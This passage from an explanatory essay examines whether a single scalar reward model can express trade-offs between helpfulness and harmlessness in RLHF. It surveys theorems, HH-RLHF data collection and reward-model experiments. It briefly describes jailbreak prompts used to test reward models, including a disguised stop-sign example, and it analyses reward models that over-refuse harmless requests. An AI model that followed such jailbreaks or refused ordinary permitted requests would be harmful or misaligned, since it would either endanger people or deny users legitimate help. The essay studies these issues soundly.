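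Their first theorem concerns rankings that depend only on a policy's average returns on several objectives. If a scalar Markovian reward expresses such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards expresses it too. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Any two policies that do equally well on every objective must also have equal average returns under the single reward. A linear function can only meet that condition if it is a weighted sum of the objectives' returns.

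Skalse and Abate compare this to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of a group's members. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member's expected utility is the same under both, then the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities. Extending this to reinforcement learning takes some work, because the theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and considers every possible gamble over them, while an agent may have infinitely many possible histories and can produce only some of the gambles over them.

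The theorem shows that, except in trivial cases, no scalar Markovian reward can rank policies by their worst average return across the objectives, or lexicographically, meaning by one objective first, with another used only to break ties. Such a reward also cannot rank them by one objective subject to a minimum on another. The 5% cap is an example of this kind of constraint, with harmlessness of at least 95% as the minimum.

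A single reward model can reward balance between the two scores within each answer, but it can't require balance between a policy's average scores. The theorem is therefore consistent with the earlier result that a single reward model can output the minimum of two scores. Suppose a better partial answer scores 0.5 on both criteria. A policy that always gives it has the same average scores as a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal, so any ranking based only on average scores must place the two equally. A reward model that outputs the smaller score of each response gives the better partial answer 0.5 and the coin flip 0. Its ranking isn't a function of the averages, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

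Skalse and Abate's second main result concerns risk aversion. In their example, we might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the risky one averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility function that flattens out as the total rises, such as the square root. The value of one more point then depends on how many points the agent already has. Under the square root, the first point adds 1 and the fifth adds only about 0.24, but a Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, which may not show which point it is. They prove that if two reward functions rank all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, each return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. This excludes all the standard risk-averse utilities.

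Skalse and Abate also describe an exception that covers most of RLHF. If each state can be reached in only one way, as in a tree, and the agent receives no further reward after reaching the end of a branch, a reward function can make the return equal any transformation of the original return. Text generation meets these conditions, because each new token extends a complete record of what came before and the reward model scores the finished response. A developer could therefore replace a response's reward with its square root, and the safe option in the example would win by about 2.24 to 1.66. Skalse and Abate give the exception little weight because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and the result would not carry over to another one. This objection is rather weak for a chatbot, since the way text grows is known and the reward model's input includes all of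 it. The objection is somewhat stronger when a model acts in the outside world and the reward model's input includes only part of the consequences.

The definition of a task also affects what a reward can express. If expressing a task only meant making the desired policy optimal, a Markovian reward could express any policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises, such as "always give the partial answer". Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter definition, in which the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely reaches the optimum. They add that most methods for learning rewards from people assume a scalar Markovian reward, and that this assumption will often be wrong.

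### Is a scalar reward enough?

These results bear on a wider argument about reinforcement learning. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that maximising a scalar reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities, including knowledge, learning and perception. They held that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities, and they regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. One of them, Richard Sutton, had reportedly said after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

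*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied that a linear weighting of objectives rules out solutions in concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. It also argued that lists of rewards are the more general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry and methods for lists therefore cover both.

The point about dents is correct for weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The lexicographic argument fails for a finite list of responses, because a developer can sort them by harmlessness, break ties by helpfulness and number them from worst to best. Those numbers are a scalar reward that represents the lexicographic ordering. The lexicographic argument does work for average scores, which vary continuously as the policy's probabilities change.

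In their post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that a non-linear rule can fix the problem with weighted sums, but they list its drawbacks. Their example is maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold. The agent may reach the threshold and later fall back below it, so the true reward is known only at the end of the episode. Until then the agent gets zero, which makes learning slow. In an unpredictable environment, the best action also depends on the rewards so far, so the agent's state has to include them. Finally, an agent trained on a reward that combines the objectives in advance can optimise the expected scalarised return, which applies the rule to each outcome before averaging, but not the scalarised expected return, which applies the rule to the averages.

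RLHF already has the first two of these difficulties, since its reward arrives at the end of the response whatever rule the developer uses, and the model's state already includes everything it has written. The third remains because the minimum, like the product, favours the partial answer when applied to each response and the coin flip when applied to the averages. A single reward model can be trained to prefer the policy with reliable compromises, which is probably the better criterion for one user with one question but the wrong one for an objective about the whole population of answers.

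Smith and his co-authors draw a related distinction between combining objectives in the reward and combining them when choosing an action, as their agent does. If an action is a complete response with known scores, the two methods give the same result, because there is nothing to average. In a conversation, they can give different results. Suppose the model can ask the novelist a clarifying question, which leads to the full answer half the time and the refusal otherwise. Asking has average scores of (0.5, 0.5). Taking the smaller average gives 0.5, so asking beats the partial answer. Taking the smaller score at the end of each conversation and then averaging gives 0, so asking loses. One co-author described transforming the rewards first as more risk-averse, because bad outcomes can't average out over time, and said it slows learning.

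The strongest remaining argument for keeping the objectives apart is that people's priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a combined reward must learn a new policy when that reward changes, whereas an agent that learned about each objective separately can adapt much faster. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on using these methods for pluralistic alignment, bases the choice of approach on how well the developer knows the desired trade-off. If the trade-off is known and fixed, the agent can learn one optimal policy. If it is unknown, likely to change or hard to write down, the agent can learn a set of policies and leave the choice among them until the system is running. This argument concerns convenience and control and is compatible with a single reward model being able to express any fixed trade-off between responses.

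### Training on an objective that is non-linear in the policy

Developers can also change the objective. Takakura and colleagues did so for models that use best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one that scores highest on some reward. They trained a policy so that users with different priorities would each get a good answer after that selection. The objective is a weighted sum, but each term is the average helpfulness or harmlessness of the selected response, which is not linear in the policy's probabilities.

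With the novelist's request and N = 4, suppose the policy gives the full answer with probability p and refuses otherwise. Selecting for helpfulness returns the full answer unless all four samples are refusals, and selecting for harmlessness returns a refusal unless all four are full answers. The equal-weight objective is

$$\tfrac12\left[1-(1-p)^4\right]+\tfrac12\left[1-p^4\right]$$

The score is 0.5 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 0.94 when p = 0.5. An even mixture is now strictly better than either pure policy, which is impossible under an average reward. A policy that always gives the partial answer scores only 0.4, because selecting among four copies of the same answer does not raise the score.

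So this kind of non-linearity makes compromise responses less likely. Takakura and colleagues illustrate this with responses placed on a scale from 0 to 1, where one reward is 1 − y² and the other is 1 − (1 − y)². The middle response scores 0.75 on both, which is above the straight line joining the scores of the two extremes, so an equal-weight sum always selects it. With best-of-2 selection, the optimal policy spreads its responses evenly along the scale, and with larger N it concentrates them near the two ends.

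Their training algorithm is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. At each step, the variant replaces a response's reward with the rate at which the whole objective would rise if the policy made that response slightly more likely. In the novelist's case, the full answer's effective reward is about 1 above the refusal's at p = 0.2, equal to it at p = 0.5 and about 1 below it at p = 0.8. Each step uses an ordinary scalar reward, but that reward changes as the policy does. The paper proves that the method converges for best-of-N objectives when the policy can be any probability distribution, but this doesn't guarantee convergence for an actual network, whose parameters are much harder to optimise.

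For the main experiment, Takakura and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained separate 4-billion-parameter reward models for the two objectives, then used them to train a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Alpaca, varying the weight between the objectives. To keep the comparison fair, they held every policy at about the same distance from the starting model. Reward models with 32 billion parameters then scored the responses to 1,000 prompts.

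Without best-of-N sampling at the end, the new method did not outperform standard training on a weighted sum of the two scores. This is expected, since standard training directly optimises that sum. With best-of-4 sampling, the new method achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness. The authors report the same pattern for best-of-8 and for Mistral 7B, another language model.

The improvement depends on selecting by the right criterion for each user. A system that selects for helpfulness when a robber asks returns the full plan about 94% of the time under the even mixture above. The judges were reward models rather than people. Both training methods used separate scores, so the experiment didn't test a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons.

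The same algorithm can handle other objectives that depend on the whole distribution of responses, such as the average reward among the worst few per cent of answers (a standard measure of risk in finance) or a bonus for variety. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot give a variety bonus, because its input doesn't include the policy's other responses.

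## Do the human comparisons contain a trade-off to learn?

A single reward model can learn a trade-off only if the comparisons it trains on depend on one. Much of the research on helpfulness and harmlessness, including the experiment by Takakura and colleagues, uses HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The people who made those comparisons judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks.

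### How Anthropic collected its comparisons

Most of the raters were American workers hired through Mechanical Turk. They chatted with language models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the response they rejected counts as the better one. The main dataset holds about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. A later batch added 22,000 more, all on helpfulness.

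If both groups of raters had seen the three answers to the novelist, they would have ranked them in opposite orders, with the partial answer second both times. No rater would have had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

The interface let raters indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A red-teamer's judgment that the full answer was appalling therefore counts the same as a judgment that it was moderately worse.

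### What training does with a hidden criterion

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out what Bradley–Terry training does with such data in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In HH-RLHF, the criterion is hidden context because the reward model receives the prompt and response but not the question the rater was answering.

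Their main theorem is that the trained model ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer a response to the others in a pool. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their rank. To see why the theorem holds, consider the condition that the rewards satisfy when the loss is at its minimum. For every response a,

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c)$$

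The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for response a if a is compared once with every other response. The right side is the average number of wins a gets from the raters in those comparisons. A response with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so it must also have more wins from the raters on average.

A model can match these totals without matching the percentage for each pair. In an example from the paper, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons, but B beats C by so much that B's Borda count is 0.60 and A's is 0.57, so training ranks B first.

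A further proposition in the paper rewrites the Borda count as an average over the hidden context. For each criterion, take the response's quantile, meaning the share of the pool that it beats on that criterion. Ties count as half a win, and each response ties with itself. The Borda count is the average of these quantiles, weighted by how often raters use each criterion. If raters judge helpfulness in a share q of the comparisons and harmlessness in the rest, it follows that

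$$\text{Borda count}=q\cdot F_{\text{helpful}}+(1-q)\cdot F_{\text{harmless}}$$

where the two F terms are the response's quantiles. This formula is an inference from the general proposition, not a result that the paper states for HH-RLHF. If it is right, a single reward model trained on narrow judgements ranks responses by a weighted sum after all. The scale is different, since quantiles replace log-odds, and the developer sets the weight by deciding how many comparisons of each kind to buy. With 96,000 and 44,000 comparisons, q would be 0.69.

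The inference assumes that all comparisons for a prompt draw evenly on one pool of responses, that the rater's criterion does not depend on the prompt or the pair, that the network can give any response any reward, and that the data are unlimited. The formula also assumes that raters never make mistakes in applying their own criterion. Dropping this last assumption changes little, because the total is still a weighted sum, with each quantile replaced by an average win rate among the raters who use that criterion.

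### The novelist's answers in two different pools

The table gives the quantiles for a pool of three and a pool of five. The larger pool adds two clumsy drafts of the partial answer. Both drafts are less helpful and more harmful than the partial answer, but they are more helpful than the refusal and less harmful than the full answer.

| Response | Helpfulness and harmlessness quantiles, pool of three | Borda count at q = 0.5 | Helpfulness and harmlessness quantiles, pool of five | Borda count at q = 0.5 |
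|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Partial answer | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the pool of three, the partial answer gets 0.5 whatever q is. The full answer gets 0.17 + 0.67q and the refusal gets 0.83 − 0.67q, so one of them beats the partial answer unless q is exactly 0.5, when all three tie. The partial answer's quality doesn't affect this result. An excellent compromise with scores of (0.9, 0.9) and a feeble one with (0.1, 0.1) would both rank second on both measures, so both would get 0.5.

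In the pool of five, the partial answer wins by 0.7 to 0.5 at q = 0.5, and it wins for any q between 0.25 and 0.75. Nobody's opinion of the three original answers has changed. If each draft beats the other on one criterion, the fitted reward of the partial answer is about 0.9 higher than that of the full answer, so the model predicts that 71% of raters prefer the partial answer, although they split evenly.

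With q = 0.5 and n responses in the pool, a response's Borda count is 0.5 plus (D − U)/2n, where D is the number of responses it beats on both criteria and U is the number that beat it on both. The full answer is the most helpful and the most harmful, so D and U are both zero and its count is 0.5 in any pool, as is the refusal's. The partial answer is Pareto-optimal, so U is zero and its count can never fall below theirs.

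This differs from the equal-weight sum of the illustrative scores, which ranks the partial answer last. Even narrow judgements therefore give some support to the claim that a single reward model escapes the convex-hull limit. But the model hasn't learned that the compromise is good, because the feeble partial answer would win just as easily if the pool contained two worse drafts.

The limit also applies on the new scale. Suppose we add a bolder partial answer to the pool of five. It is more helpful than the original partial answer, and more harmful than both drafts but less harmful than the full answer. This answer is Pareto-optimal, with quantiles of 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness. It beats the full answer only when q is below 0.5, and the original partial answer only when q is above 0.75, so no value of q makes it win.

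Disagreement among raters restores some information about quality, because a close second loses fewer votes than a distant one. If raters on each criterion follow the Bradley–Terry model with the illustrative scores as rewards, then in the pool of three at q = 0.5, the partial answer wins 48% of its comparisons and the other two win 51% each. The partial answer would need scores above 0.5 to come first, which the equal-weight sum also requires. As raters get noisier, the single model gets closer to the weighted sum it was supposed to improve on.

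None of this shows how much harm a response does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. In their proof, option A is worth 0 to everyone. Option B is worth either 3 to half the raters and −1 to the others, or 1 to half and −3 to the others. B is better on average in the first case and worse in the second, but the raters split evenly in both. If A is the refusal and B the full answer, the votes are the same whether the robbery plan would cause minor trouble or many deaths.

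### Reading the criterion off the prompt

The main objection to applying the theorem to HH-RLHF is that the criterion isn't really hidden. People doing the helpfulness task mostly asked ordinary questions, while red-teamers asked how to do harm, so the prompt shows which task it came from. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their first reward models, trained on the original labels, identified the type of prompt and scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to harmless ones by helpfulness.

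Bai and colleagues had reported much the same behaviour as a success. They found that models trained on both datasets could "learn the right lessons and behave helpfully when appropriate" while still favouring polite refusals of harmful requests. A developer would want a chatbot to behave this way on most prompts, but doing so doesn't require trading off the criteria on a single prompt, because the model only has to identify which one applies.

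The Borda formula still describes this situation if q varies with the prompt. For a question about baking, q is close to 1 and the most helpful response wins. For an open request for a robbery plan, q is close to 0 because hardly anyone judged helpfulness on prompts like that, so the refusal wins. The novelist's request resembles both kinds of prompt. If the model treats it as 80% likely to come from a red-teamer, q is 0.2, and in the pool of five the refusal scores 0.74 and the partial answer 0.70. The result depends on how suspicious the request looks, and raters never had to judge how much the partial answer is worth.

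A fixed weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness can produce much of the same switching as a weight that changes with the prompt, though the changing weight is more flexible. All sensible answers to a baking question are about equally harmless, so their ranking depends on helpfulness at any positive weight on helpfulness. A reward model that favors refusing to help with a robbery and favors helping with baking is therefore weak evidence of a non-linear trade-off.

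Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested what happens when a prompt is no longer tied to one criterion. They treat the rater's criterion as a confounder, a variable that influences both the prompts people write and the responses they choose. Their data came from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who had used the language model GPT-3.5 to add harmlessness labels to HH-RLHF responses from the helpfulness task, and helpfulness labels to those from the harmlessness task.

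They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons. In one set, the criterion always matched the type of prompt, as in the original data. In the others, it matched in 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% or 50% of cases, and at 50% the prompt gave no clue to the criterion. They trained three kinds of reward model on top of a frozen language model and supplied the criterion to all three. The base model received it as an extra input. The multihead model computed shared features of the text and used a separate output for each criterion. The adversarial model added a penalty if a second network could predict the criterion from those shared features.

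The table gives their accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | Always matched in training: matched tests | Always matched in training: mismatched tests | Matched half the time: matched tests | Matched half the time: mismatched tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.1% | 54.9% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| Multihead | 67.9% | 53.8% | 66.0% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 68.4% | 53.5% | 66.3% | 63.7% |

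When prompt and criterion always matched in training, all three models did only slightly better than guessing on mismatched tests. They had learned little about which of two responses to a dangerous request is more helpful, or which of two responses to an innocent request is more harmful. A trade-off on the novelist's request depends on the first of these judgments. The adversarial penalty helped when the training data included some mismatched examples (58.9% against 55.9% for the base model when 90% of the data matched), but not when it included none.

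The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. All the mismatched labels came from GPT-3.5, which agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time when it judged by the same criterion. A model trained on fully matched data had no GPT-3.5 labels in its training set, so some of its errors may reflect differences between the labellers. A normal single reward model also isn't given the criterion, so these accuracies don't directly measure what it learns.

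Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that developers should collect data in a way that breaks such correlations, ideally by assigning prompts and responses to raters at random. For helpfulness and harmlessness, this would teach a reward model how helpful the answers to dangerous prompts are. But it would also make the criterion independent of the prompt, as the Borda formula assumes. If the model still wasn't given the criterion, it would rank responses by the weighted sum of quantiles. Random assignment also wouldn't give raters a reason to compare a gain in helpfulness with a loss in harmlessness.

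### Jailbreak prompts and distributions of reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to study a criterion that was really hidden, so they used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of HH-RLHF under the opposite criterion. They based their instructions to GPT-3.5 on Anthropic's instructions to its raters. The list of harmful behaviours includes responses that are "inappropriate and unhelpful", so even the narrow judgements may not have kept helpfulness and harmlessness entirely separate.

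They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 into reward models and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. One prompt asks for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe response and one harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness judgements scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases. The model trained on harmlessness judgements did so in 3.7% of cases, but was no better than chance at predicting which response to an ordinary request raters found more helpful. The model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases and predicted helpfulness judgements with 68.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on helpfulness alone.

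The authors conclude that training one reward model on two competing criteria is a cause of jailbreaks. That is plausible for their relabelled data, where helpfulness can outweigh harmlessness on any prompt. With the original labels, a jailbreak prompt disguised as an innocent request could instead lead a model that switches criteria by prompt to apply the wrong one. In either case, the experiment offered only a safe response and a harmful one, so it couldn't show how the models rank a partial answer.

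Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. Depending on the version, the network outputs either the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution or probabilities for ten evenly spaced reward levels. Training makes the observed choices as likely as possible, assuming that each choice compares one random draw from each response's distribution. A response that some raters consistently favour and others consistently reject should end up with a wide distribution.

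The method did detect the mixture of criteria. In the normal version, the text of the response accounted for 89% of the variation in reward when all the judgements concerned helpfulness and 77% when they all concerned harmlessness, but only 53% for the combined data. The authors then ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their distributions, which penalises a response that does badly under either criterion. This is how often each model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response:

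| Reward model | Ranking by average | Ranking by bottom 1% | Helpfulness accuracy, by average and by bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | not available | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4%, 66.4% |
| Ten levels | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2%, 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by their average scores, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one, so the improvement came from the cautious rule. Under ideal conditions, the bottom 1% of a response's score distribution is the lower of its two scores, so the cautious rule ranks responses by their lower score and puts the partial answer first. A developer can therefore get a rule that is non-linear in the scores from narrow judgements, but the developer chooses that rule, and the raters' preferences don't imply it.

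The comparisons also have to show how contested each response is, and they don't always. In the pool of three at q = 0.5, raters split evenly on every pair, just as they would if the three responses were identical and nobody disagreed about them. In the pool of five, the partial answer beats the drafts every time but the full answer beats them only half the time, which is a sign that the full answer divides the raters.

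Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that a separate distribution for each response also loses information about which raters liked which responses. Suppose one conversation contains two responses that are helpful but harmful, and another contains one of these followed by a refusal. If each response divides the raters in the same proportions, the distributions look alike, even though the first conversation is terrible on harmlessness and the second is mixed on both criteria. They accept that this doesn't matter when a model is scored on one response at a time.

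Their alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions. The algorithm starts with random candidates, shuffles the comparisons, and keeps the candidates that get the first comparison right, then those that also get the second right, and so on. It skips any comparison that no remaining candidate gets right. Repeating this with new orders, and adding small random changes to the remaining candidates, produces a varied set of reward functions. Ideally, one would match the helpfulness raters and another the red-teamers, without anyone labelling the comparisons. But if a developer wants one number per response, someone still has to decide how to combine the reward functions.

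### One overall judgement

If raters choose the better response overall, they have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness themselves, and a reward model can learn that trade-off from their choices. Most people who chat with a model and rate its answers do something like this, but how much their ratings reveal about harm is a separate question.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset of this kind collected in late 2023. It covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants first stated how important various qualities of a response were to them, from 0 to 100. They then wrote their own prompts, saw up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, and gave each response a single rating from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues estimated how features of the text related to these ratings, comparing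 responses to the same prompt and controlling for which model wrote them.

Length had the strongest association. A response one standard deviation longer than the others got 5.56 more points, other things being equal. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer points, with a smaller penalty in conversations about controversial topics. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16).

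The participants did care about harm, giving safety an average importance of 80.5, although they rated helpfulness higher at 89.6. Phrases expressing caution are a poor measure of safety, since they were practically unrelated to how safe participants thought a response was. When Chen and colleagues instead measured qualities by how other participants perceived each model, people who stressed a quality tended to favour models that others thought had it.

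A better explanation is that safety rarely differed enough to affect the rating. Participants gave their chosen responses an average of 85.1 for safety, the highest of the seven qualities they assessed. Few people ask how to rob a bank in an ordinary conversation, and if all the responses are safe, the ratings can't show how much helpfulness a person would give up for more safety. The rater is also the user, so someone planning a robbery would rate a full answer highly because the harm falls on someone else. Overall judgements can reflect such harm only if researchers ask raters to consider it, as the LessWrong proposal does by asking which response is better for humanity.

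The PRISM ratings contain a hint of non-linearity. A linear model correctly predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher about 66% of the time. A more flexible model that could represent interactions between features was 0.76 percentage points more accurate than a linear model trained on the same pairs with the same inputs. But those features were things like length, formatting and relevance, so the improvement may have nothing to do with helpfulness and harm.

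A reward model can learn a trade-off from overall judgements only through pairs in which the criteria conflict. If one response is both more helpful and less harmful, everyone who values both qualities prefers it, however they weigh the two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much this matters using UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. They labelled the response with the higher weighted average as better, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on these labels without the scores. They varied how strongly the differences in the two scores were correlated across the training pairs, then tested the models on pairs where the two scores favoured different responses.

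Accuracy on the conflicting pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. Accuracy on new pairs resembling the training data fell much less, from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. If the differences follow a normal distribution, half of all pairs conflict when there is no correlation, but only about 14% do at 0.9. The rule in this experiment was a weighted sum. A non-linear rule would be harder to learn from the same comparisons, because the model would need conflicting pairs at many levels of helpfulness and harm to learn how the trade-off between them changes.

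## What do reward models trained on both objectives actually prefer?

The most direct way to test a finished reward model is to give it a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer to the same request and see which scores highest. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Let Them Down Easy!* and also asked people to rate the same kinds of response.

### How users and reward models score partial answers

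Zheng and colleagues collected requests that look neutral on their own and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, one request is for common methods of preventing network intrusions, and the person asking is either an IT specialist protecting a company or someone who wants to get past the defences. GPT-4o then wrote five responses to each request. A direct refusal declines in a few words, while an explanation-based refusal adds a reason. A redirection declines but offers related information. Partial compliance discusses the topic in general terms and leaves out anything a person could act on, without saying so. Full compliance answers the question.

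The study had 480 participants in the United States. Each played a user with a stated motive in eight exchanges and rated every response on seven-point scales, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. The paper's regression implies these averages:

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 3.41 |
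| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Explanation-based refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 5.15 |

Participants rated partial compliance second to full compliance and well ahead of anything that openly refused. Their assigned motive made little difference. In a more detailed regression, the summed coefficients put full compliance ahead of partial compliance on helpfulness by about 1.6 points for benign motives and 1.3 for malicious ones. Even participants playing a malicious user rated the full answer more ethically appropriate, by about 0.6 points. The requests included the benefits of a balanced diet and how vaccines work, and the researchers screened every response for harmful content, which makes this result less alarming.

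They then used five openly available reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, to score the same five strategies. They wrote 45 requests themselves and took 440 from CASE-Bench, a dataset of requests that look harmful but can be innocent in context. Each request appeared in three versions, with no stated motive, a benign motive or a malicious motive.

On the researchers' own requests, most reward models favoured full and partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct and explanation-based refusals when it was malicious. On CASE-Bench, QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the other models ranked it lower. On both sets of requests, partial compliance was often the lowest-ranked of the four strategies that withhold something, and several models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. The paper's statement that models favoured partial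 compliance in benign contexts is slightly at odds with this, though the models presumably varied. The models' overall ranking clearly differed from that of users, who preferred partial compliance to every kind of open refusal.

If these models treated the novelist's three answers the same way, they would usually rank the refusal first when he looked suspicious and the full answer first when he did not. They would rarely rank the partial answer first. A weighted sum could produce the same pattern, so the study does not support the suggestion that trained reward models have probably learned non-linear trade-offs.

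It isn't strong evidence against the suggestion either. Participants rated full compliance highest on both helpfulness and appropriateness, and rated partial compliance above every open refusal on both. Any rule that rewards both qualities, linear or not, would rank full compliance first and partial compliance second. A reward model that puts partial compliance last must be scoring the responses differently from the participants, and changing how it combines the two scores would not fix that.

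The partial answers were also worse than the novelist's. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make them "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", whereas an account of how robberies unfold and go wrong could be specific and useful to a writer. A reward model might give the vague answers low scores just for being vague. A test of the convex-hull limit would need good partial answers, along with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores showing that no weighted sum would rank them first.

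### What changing the mixture of comparisons does

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They raised the share of harmlessness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and kept the total number of comparisons the same. Models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other.

A model that scores below chance ranks the wrong response higher more often than the right one. In the pairs that red-teamers judged, the response that looked more helpful was usually the one they called more harmful. The data therefore contain many pairs in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, although no rater weighed both.

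Models trained on a mixture did well on both kinds of comparison, and the exact proportions mattered less for larger models, which suggests that larger models were better at recognising which criterion applied. If a model could not tell which criterion a rater had used, the Borda formula would apply, and raising the helpfulness share from 40% to 60% would change the winner in the pool of three from the refusal to the full answer. A model that can infer the criterion from the prompt only needs enough examples of each kind.

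### Fifty-four small reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained specialised and mixed reward models and then examined their internal workings. They started with six small language models, three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and trained three versions of each: one on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models, and tested these on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from three public reward-model benchmarks.

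This is how often the models ranked the correct response first on six of the tasks:

| Task | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (AlpacaEval Hard) | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Requests paired with a tempting answer to a similar question (LLMBar Neighbor) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| Offensive requests, refusal correct | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
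| Dangerous requests, refusal correct | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Harmful requests in XSTest, refusal correct | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words in XSTest, answer correct | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

Each specialised model came close to having one fixed preference, either for refusing or for answering. The mixed models behaved almost exactly like the helpfulness models on ordinary requests and much more like the harmlessness models on offensive ones. They averaged 75% on the two XSTest tasks, while each specialised model averaged about 52%. By this measure, training on both kinds of comparison taught the mixed models when to refuse, which neither specialised model had learned. They learned it imperfectly, since they still preferred a harmful answer to a refusal on most of the dangerous requests.

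Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise what the mixed models lost. They define retention as the share of items the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialised model got right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on harmlessness tasks, which they take as a sign of substantial interference between the objectives.

The definition makes retention look worse than it is. Suppose one specialised model always prefers the refusal and the other always prefers the answer. One of them is then right on every item, even though neither distinguishes between requests, so retention equals the mixed model's accuracy. The reported retention figures are close to the mixed models' accuracy. For the XSTest requests that call for a refusal, retention was 0.864 and accuracy was 86.1%, and for the dangerous requests the figures were 0.426 and 41.6%.

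Something similar may explain why the harmlessness models did so well on the deceptive LLMBar task. On ordinary requests, these models scored the worse response higher 84% of the time. A model that gives low scores to helpful-looking text will do well on a test where the helpful-looking answer is wrong. The paper suggests that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to superficially helpful answers, but I see no need to assume that to explain the result.

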